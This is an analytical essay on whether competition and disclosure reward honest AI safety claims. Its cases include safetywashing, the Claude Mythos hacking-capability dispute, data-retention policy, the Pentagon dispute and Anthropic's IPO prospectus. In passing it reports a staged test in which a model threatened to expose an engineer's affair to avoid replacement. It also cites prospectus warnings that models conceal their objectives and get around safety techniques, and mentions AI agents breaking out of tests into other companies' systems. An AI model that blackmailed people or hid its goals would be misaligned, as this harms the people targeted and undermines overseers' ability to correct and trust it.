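Unravelling also requires claims that somebody can verify. Grossman assumes that sellers cannot lie, and he notes that a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" has told patients nothing they can check. If the worst of the five developers can claim a score of 5 without risk, buyers will ignore every claimed score and pay all five the same. Others can test an AI developer's report of how often its model refused a public set of harmful requests, provided they can use the same version of the model. It is much harder to check claims about internal reviews or claims that a model lacks some ability.

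### Buyers who do not suspect silence

Even free and verifiable disclosure can fail if buyers are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

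Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing numbers. If unravelling had worked fully, receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a number was withheld, and senders would have had no reason to hide any higher number. Senders who expected more generous guesses withheld more. On average they were right about how receivers would behave, so hiding unfavourable numbers was a sensible response.

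A hypothetical example shows why receivers can remain too trusting. If they guess 2.2 when a sender shows them nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. If senders hide only the 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess 0.7 too high. They will correct this only if they learn what the hidden numbers were. Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among players who had not received repeated feedback.

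Buyers of AI rarely get such feedback about dangerous abilities, because safety is largely a credence good. But a large business customer or a government can ask for the missing evidence and refuse to buy without it. The game also had no rival or journalist to point out a missing number, so it may understate how suspicious buyers become in a market where someone has reason to do so.

### Promises that cost something

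A careful developer that cannot prove its quality can still send what economists call a costly signal, by doing something that a careless developer would not find worth copying. Suppose buyers would pay a developer $10 million more if they thought it was careful, and a developer offers to pay them $100 million if its model leaks their data. A careful developer with a 2 per cent chance of a leak expects to pay out $2 million, so it expects to gain $8 million from the offer. A careless developer with a 20 per cent chance would expect to pay out $20 million and lose $10 million overall, so it does not make the offer, and buyers can tell the two apart.

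Suppose instead that the developers could each spend $5 million on an advertising campaign about safety. If buyers believed the campaign, each developer would gain $5 million after paying for it, so both would run it and buyers would learn nothing from it. Spending on a signal is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest company would have to pay more for the signal than an honest one, or would gain less from it.

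The offer to pay for a leak is a warranty. In a model by the economist Michael Spence, better firms offer larger warranties, which reveals their quality. In Grossman's model of a single seller, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, so the seller offers a full one whatever its quality. The warranty therefore doesn't reveal how good the product is, but buyers don't need to know, because the seller will cover their loss.

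Both models apply only when buyer and seller can observe the failure, such as a car breaking down. They may both be able to observe a data leak, but usually not an AI model helping a stranger grow a pathogen. Grossman's main argument also assumes that buyers cannot cause the failure themselves, whereas people can deliberately provoke an AI model into giving a harmful answer. A warranty pays the customer, but many of the people AI can harm are not customers.

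Over about four months in late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to indemnify business customers against certain third-party copyright claims over their models' output. This looks like a race to the top on a point that customers' lawyers could check by reading the contract. The promises are evidence of the companies' confidence about copyright, but not of their confidence about the risk of weapons or cyberattacks.

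Insurance can also signal that a developer is careful if the insurer inspects developers and charges careless ones more. An insurer has good reason to inspect closely, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk. But insurers normally use past claims to price a risk, and the worst AI risks have produced few or no claims. If an insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges both the same premium, and buyers learn nothing from knowing that a developer is insured.

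A company can also hold back a product. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said this had "real commercial consequences". A delay can be convincing evidence that a company cares about safety if it costs more in sales than the better reputation is worth, because a company that cared only about profit would not accept the loss. But a company whose product is unfinished, or that lacks the computers to serve many customers, gives up very little by waiting and can still describe the delay as caution. Buyers who have never used the withheld model cannot easily tell these delays apart.

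## The view that safety claims are a sales tool

A third group of critics thinks safety claims mainly help companies sell their products. Some say developers exaggerate how safe they are to reassure customers. Others say developers exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because a model that could break into a bank sounds capable enough to be worth paying for. A company can do both by announcing a dangerous model and presenting itself as careful enough to handle it.

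A claim that helps sales can still be true. A carmaker that advertises its crash-test results wants to sell cars, but the results may be accurate. The profit motive is a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

### Exaggerating safety

Critics call this practice safetywashing, which means presenting work or results as safety progress when they are not, or when the progress is much smaller than claimed. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 LessWrong post, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look better for the environment than they are. Its main example of greenwashing is the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly reserve in California at little expense and, according to the post, has spent many millions of dollars on television advertisements about it. The post predicted similar behaviour in AI as AI safety attracted more money and attention.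 It cited a start-up that planned to train models to use every software tool and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

People who took up the term "safetywashing" in 2023 described several ways a company can do it. It can choose whichever kind of safety research suits its business, or count work on biased or hateful answers as "safety" when its audience is worried about catastrophes. It can feature a safety team in interviews without giving the team the power to delay a product. It can also dismiss the worries as crazy, which makes doing little look reasonable. These techniques can lead people who want to reduce the danger to work for or invest in a company that adds to it. A company that already gets credit for safety also has less incentive to improve. A later statistical study applied the term to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly follow a model's general ability.

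*Safetywashing* qualifies its own comparison. According to the post, hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, although they also save hotels money, and some of the people who put them up probably care about the result. A safety team that a company set up for publicity could likewise do useful research. The post also includes a warning that its Chevron figures come from a book hostile to the company.

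A bigger difficulty is that AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real and which methods reduce them, whereas outsiders can measure an oil company's emissions. Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely may sincerely believe that reducing bias is the most useful safety work. "Safetywashing" could then become an insult for anyone with different priorities. Comparing a company's claims with its own evidence is fairer. If a filter stops 90 per cent of attacks in a company's tests, but the company claims on its website that the filter makes the model safe, a critic can object without a theory of AI safety.

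### Certificates and advertisements

Large developers usually have a trust page, where business customers can find certificates and audit reports. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside body had found that the company had the policies, responsibilities and risk reviews that the standard requires. Such a body does not decide how much risk is acceptable or test whether Claude would help someone build a weapon. Trust pages also commonly offer SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a company's controls in areas such as data security. These documents are useful to customers who want to know, for example, whether a supplier controls who can read their files. But a company is safetywashing when it uses them as evidence that its model is safe.

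Companies also advertise their restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots interrupted personal advice to promote products. The message was that advertising was coming to AI but not to Claude. OpenAI had recently announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said OpenAI would never run advertisements in the way they showed. Any user could easily check whether Claude showed advertisements, and the dispute was about how Anthropic had portrayed a rival.

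Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4 called it the world's best coding model and mentioned extensive testing to reduce risk. The announcement left out a staged test described in the system card, in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to expose him. A company that cared only about sales would presumably have left this out of the system card too. But the result also made headlines, and a cynic could reply that scheming makes a model seem advanced.

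### Exaggerating danger

Altman accused Anthropic of using safety claims as a sales tool on a podcast released on 21 April 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based* reports that he called this "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million.

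Altman runs OpenAI, a competitor that soon took a similar precaution. In early May, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI's decision makes the restriction on Mythos look less like a stunt, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's warning was sincere.

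Other critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules of its industry to protect itself from competitors. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

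A rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take about 0.3 per cent of revenue from a company with annual sales of $7 billion, which was Anthropic's rate at the time, but 20 per cent from a company with sales of $100 million, so the large company might welcome it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

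The exemption rebuts most of the charge about start-ups. Anthropic and its main rivals already had the kind of safety frameworks that SB 53 makes developers publish, so that requirement was unlikely to burden those rivals much more than Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill. If the law had mainly protected large developers from small ones, other major companies would have had reason to support it too.

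In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human help, and US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. LeCun thought these people were targeting open models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he also described the studies behind such warnings as questionable. He had earlier accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*.

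An exemption for small companies does not fully answer LeCun, because a rule could burden open models whatever the size of their developer. For example, no developer, large or small, can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In August 2026 Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open models while addressing their particular risks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He did not settle then the details that would determine whether such rules would shut out open models.

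Security specialists had a more practical complaint about the November report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one who objected that the report contained none of the technical traces that help other organisations recognise an attack. A warning meant to protect people should include that information, but Anthropic could have shared it privately with victims and the authorities, so its absence from a public report is only weak evidence that the company wanted publicity.

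Most of the people in this argument have a commercial interest in it. LeCun worked for a company that released open models, Sacks is a technology investor, and Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, is a partner in a firm that has invested in Anthropic. Critics also disagree about whether fear helps sell AI. Kahn reports that another investor, Gavin Baker, blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt the industry, though they might still help Anthropic at its rivals' expense. Amodei replied that the public distrusted AI companies mainly because the companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

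### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

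Some of these claims were easy to check. The post described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers had already fixed it. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the details. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it knew about the flaw in April.

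The post was also good advertising. It named famous partners, called the model's coding scores the highest of any model so far and gave a price for continued use. When Altman joked about the bomb shelter, he left out that Anthropic was giving participants up to $100 million in free use before charging them. The system card had more than 200 pages, about six of them on cybersecurity. It compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own models, so readers could not tell from it how far ahead of rival products the model was.

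The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

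The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at attacks, but have no bearing on its claim about thousands of flaws.

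Sceptics thought Anthropic had overstated what the model could do. The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the alarm mostly "marketing hype" in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, objected that a test had switched off protections that real software would have, that open models could already do some of the same work, and that the improvement over earlier models was incremental. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, also saw incremental progress. On one benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent. The difference can sound more dramatic when stated as a failure rate, because the new model failed about half as often.

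LeCun, who had by then left Meta, called the episode "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This differs from his earlier accusation, because a company that deludes itself believes what it says. He was responding to AISLE, a security start-up, which had found that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant pieces of code, which is often the hard part. AISLE replied that cheap models can be run on all the code. People would then have to investigate the false alarms, and a model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 100,000 pieces of code produces 1,000 of them.

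In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some comparisons that had shown the two models as equals used an early version of Mythos or tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

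Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits also paid for much more searching, so the count alone cannot show whether the model is better than older ones. If a company found 50 flaws by spending $100,000 on an older model, then 2,000 by spending $10 million on a new one, it would have found 40 times as many, but at $5,000 each instead of $2,000.

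Results on individual programs were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five reports from it, one of a minor flaw and four that were false alarms. Their leader saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. Good evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws, but its claim of a leap in finding them remains uncertain.

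### The comparison with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fluent text. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that Amodei and Clark co-wrote the 2019 announcement. He accuses them of following the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He wrote this in June 2026, just after Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview with added guardrails.

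Neither a later release nor a lack of known misuse shows that the original warning was false. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer similar models widely once it had better safeguards. The two warnings also rested on different evidence. OpenAI was mostly predicting what people might do with fluent text, while Anthropic could point to flaws that software makers had already fixed. A government institute soon measured the ability of Anthropic's model to attack networks.

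### Telling a warning from an advertisement

The accuracy of a warning is a separate question from the company's motive for giving it. A hospital deciding how quickly to update its software needs to know only whether the danger is real. The motive matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the company's next claim, especially if nobody else can check that claim.

Restricting a model is weak evidence of motive, because a worried company and a publicity-seeking one might both do it. Suppose a reader thinks the two are equally likely. If a worried company would restrict the model 90 per cent of the time and a publicity-seeking one 60 per cent, the restriction raises the chance that the company is worried from 50 to only 60 per cent. Evidence is more useful when a publicity-seeking company would rarely provide it. If a worried company would publish a fair comparison with rivals' models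 half the time and a publicity-seeking one only a tenth of the time, publishing it would raise the chance from 50 to 83 per cent.

For Mythos Preview, such a comparison would have given older models and rivals' models the same budget to search the same code. It could have largely settled the question Epoch AI had to leave open. Anthropic could also have let the AI Security Institute announce the danger first and organised its partnerships without a polished launch page. But news of a secret model could have leaked, and software makers outside the partnership needed to know they should prepare.

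A warning's usefulness as a sales tool also depends on its subject. Anthropic can sell a model's dangerous skill at finding security flaws to security teams, but a report that a safeguard failed, or that a model deceived its users, is much harder to turn into a product.

Anthropic may have lost few sales because of the restriction, since some of its defenders said it already had more customers than it could serve. The political harm was clearer. In June, US export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models while OpenAI went ahead with a comparable one, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). A company that wanted only publicity would not have chosen this outcome, though Anthropic may not have foreseen it.

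Outsiders can also check the details later. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose. As it reveals more flaws, security researchers can match them to the hashes from April and judge whether the flaws were as serious as the company said.

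## Whether customers and investors pay for safety

Competition can reward honest safety claims only if somebody is willing to give something up for safety. A customer might accept a higher price, put up with some inconvenience, or turn down a more capable product. Surveys are a poor test of this willingness because respondents can say that safety matters without giving anything up. A bank's managers may rank safety first in a survey and then buy whichever model writes the best code.

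"Safety" covers several things that buyers value differently. Reliability, privacy and security protect the business that pays for them. A filter that stops a stranger from using a model to attack a hospital mostly protects outsiders, and it may sometimes block customers' legitimate work. A business can therefore pay a lot for privacy without paying anything to prevent a catastrophe.

### Business customers and the 30-day rule

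A dispute in 2026 set privacy against protection from cyberattacks. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, successors to Mythos Preview, and announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. An attacker can spread an attack over many sessions that each look harmless, so a developer that keeps no records may miss the pattern. But many business customers were used to "zero data retention", under which the developer stores nothing.

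According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had acknowledged in a report that its data-retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Some large customers objected. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed for an irrevocable promise of zero retention before it would offer Anthropic's latest model to its own customers. Nvidia kept Anthropic's models away from its more sensitive work. Booz Allen, a consultancy, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

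These customers also had something to gain from the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring. Steven Swift, who runs a security firm, told Global Security Mag that developers could not build adequate safeguards without such records. He expected customers to get used to the rule and saw little reason for any leading developer to offer zero retention.

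OpenAI did offer it, in an announcement that Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* dates to August. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement for its own rule. Records would still be kept for 30 days, but by customers, on their own cloud services and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software would scan the records for signs of sophisticated attacks and alert both the customer and Anthropic. Anthropic would not be able to read the records behind an alert, and the customer would decide how to respond. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic began releasing an early version of the system on 23 November.

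Those customers went without a safeguard for almost three months because of commercial pressure. The same pressure led Anthropic to invent a system that may give customers privacy while keeping some of the monitoring, though outsiders cannot yet tell how many attacks it will miss. OpenAI's offer was probably not the only cause, since Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was already working on an alternative. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic's head of sales for the Americas said the company had spent hundreds of hours on it with customers. Anthropic does not charge for the system, so it bears the cost of the safeguard, apart from small storage fees.

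The retention rule may have reduced Anthropic's sales. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, after growing by roughly 140 per cent in the second, based on figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions the rule among the possible reasons for the weaker quarter. But he also lists three models that users disliked, a strong competing model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip, and it is impossible to tell from total revenue how much each contributed.

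The evidence that safety helps sales has the same problem. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before. Customers that had spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 on average. These customers may trust Anthropic's safety work, but they were also buying some of the best coding models available. A fair test would compare sales of two models with similar ability and price, one of which had much better evidence of safety.

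Some customers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but only approved users can get Mythos, for work in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Safeguards that block dangerous requests can also block the work these users want to pay for.

### Consumers

Individual users matter to Anthropic partly because they can bring in their employers. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its prospectus, the document required before a public share sale, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The company says that people who see Claude's value recommend it at work. A reputation for safety could therefore be worth more than consumers' own subscriptions. But users probably base their recommendations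 mostly on what they can observe, such as whether Claude saved them an hour's work.

Consumers have a stronger personal stake in some risks than in others. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", and that the risks may be greater for children. A parent might pay to avoid those risks but would have trouble judging which chatbot is safer, because the harm may appear slowly and have other possible causes.

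### What sellers tell local governments

A government can ask for evidence before it buys. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies that is separate from the research organisation GovAI, has written a form for this called the AI FactSheet. Sellers answer 23 open questions on topics such as a system's data, testing, performance and oversight. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people. Nine worked on the sellers' side, as executives, engineers, consultants or marketing staff, and ten worked for public bodies, in areas such as procurement, privacy and information technology.

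The public bodies wanted information that would help them assess risks and choose suppliers. Sellers often saw the form as a marketing tool or a low-risk obligation, and often left out the details of design, testing and oversight that buyers needed. Kuehnert and colleagues found that sellers did this because they worried about legal risk, competitors and how readers would interpret what they wrote, and because they had little to gain from giving more detail.

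The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. It leaves each government to interpret them, and many struggle to do so. One seller could write "we test regularly for bias" and another could list its error rates for each group of residents, and both would pass the check. Unravelling doesn't work under these conditions, because it depends on buyers treating a vague answer as a bad sign, which leads good sellers to give precise ones. The coalition also keeps a public registry of forms that doubles as a searchable product catalogue, which gives sellers another reason to write them like advertisements.

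The sellers in the interviews had no more than 200 employees, and none was a frontier developer. A large developer has more staff to answer questions, but it also has more secrets and attracts more lawsuits. A buyer that asks for evidence may still fail to get it if the buyer cannot judge the answers or is willing to buy even when they are poor. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are more useful for starting a conversation, which buyers can follow with tests or an outside evaluation.

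### The Pentagon dispute

The US Defense Department had the expertise and buying power that many local governments lack, and it used them to demand fewer restrictions. It began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, but in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court petition, the company then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

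In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Contractors could then no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic had kept two promises even though it lost a very large customer by doing so, which makes its refusal a costly signal. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not that its tests for dangerous biological knowledge are thorough. Anthropic may also have expected to lose only the department's own business, and it did give up its other restrictions under pressure from the department.

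Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law and ruled that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. In September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. According to the company's petition, the majority read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a restriction meant to prevent harm can count as a security risk if it stops the buyer from using the product as it wishes.

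Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

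Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in court against Anthropic and cited the company's own warnings about the threats that frontier models pose. Those warnings could still help Anthropic's sales if they attract enough private customers to make up for lost government work.

No one has shown that customers or investors pay for safety. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Yet the number of customers spending at least $100,000 grew more than twelvefold over a year that included the designation. The dispute clearly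 did not stop Anthropic from growing, but the total doesn't show whether it frightened some customers away and attracted others who admired the refusal.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. A company can face legal liability if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so it has reason to mention dangers that it would leave out of an advertisement, and to include every danger its lawyers can think of. Anthropic's filing describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

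Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". CBS News adds that new models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. These statements weaken the company's safety claims, which rest on its evaluations.

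Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warns investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. This example fits the view that competition penalises caution, but a profit-seeking company might have paused solely to protect its most valuable property.

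Anthropic also warns in the filing that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible results, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for staff. The company expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. Its warning is more than a legal precaution, because it was already in court with the Pentagon when it wrote the filing.

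Anthropic still presents safety as a strength. Its IPO filing describes strict guardrails, programmes that limit access to trusted users and a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The company tells customers much the same, but the filing and its statements to customers differ in how firmly they commit it to accepting losses for the sake of safety.

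On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz, who often writes about the dangers of AI, read the prospectus closely and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow the advance of AI only if the rest of the industry does too.

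These statements can both be true, because Amodei was promising to be careful with Anthropic's own models, while a slowdown of the whole field requires other companies to agree. But the two statements may conflict in practice. If a rival is about to release a stronger model and Anthropic's tests are unfinished, the listing-day promise requires Anthropic to wait, which could cost shareholders money, according to the prospectus. Investors cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, because it does not plan to go public until 2027.

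### What the share price can show

Investors were willing to buy after reading these warnings. Anthropic first expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but demand was high enough for it to sell 980 million at $83. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the following Monday morning they had fallen to about $87.

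The high price shows that the risks did not deter investors, but not that they paid extra for Anthropic's safety work, because they were also buying a share of very fast growth. Investors may not look for safety when they compare AI companies. In June the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, independence in computing and the durability of its competitive advantage. It had no separate category for safety, although a serious accident could lower several of these scores.

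Shareholders also have limited reason to pay for protection against the worst accidents. Someone who buys a share for $83 can lose no more than $83 on it, whether an accident does $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, in which case much of the loss would fall on people who never invested. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has more reason to care, since a catastrophe would damage its other investments too.

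A stock-market study could in principle measure how investors react to a safety incident. If a developer's shares fell by 6 per cent on the day of an incident while shares in similar companies fell by 4 per cent, the study would attribute the 2-point difference to the incident. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, or during the other incidents that summer, so this method cannot be used for those cases.

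Anthropic's first days of trading also offer little evidence of whether investors pay for safety. AI shares were already moving sharply because of worries about debt, the prospect of tougher regulation after the midterm elections and the unexpected departure of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Shares also often swing widely after a very large offering. The financial company Truist studied 32 of the biggest and found that more than half fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year. Anthropic released its new system for monitoring misuse on the Monday its shares were trading at about $87, but nothing connects the release to the price.

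Even a clean measurement of how the share price reacted would be hard to interpret. When an AI system breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, investors learn that its developer has weak controls and may face lawsuits or delays, but also that the system is very capable. If the price barely moved, it could be because investors don't care about safety or because these two effects offset each other.

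## What developers publish and what they leave out

Most of what customers and investors know about a model's safety comes from its developer. The largest American developers now publish long documents about their models' dangerous abilities, usually on the day of release. The leading Chinese developers and Mistral, the best-known European developer, publish almost nothing on the subject.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine developers had disclosed about their leading models by 3 June 2026. The table uses its data for every model except GPT-6 Astra, whose row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Most of these companies have since released newer models.

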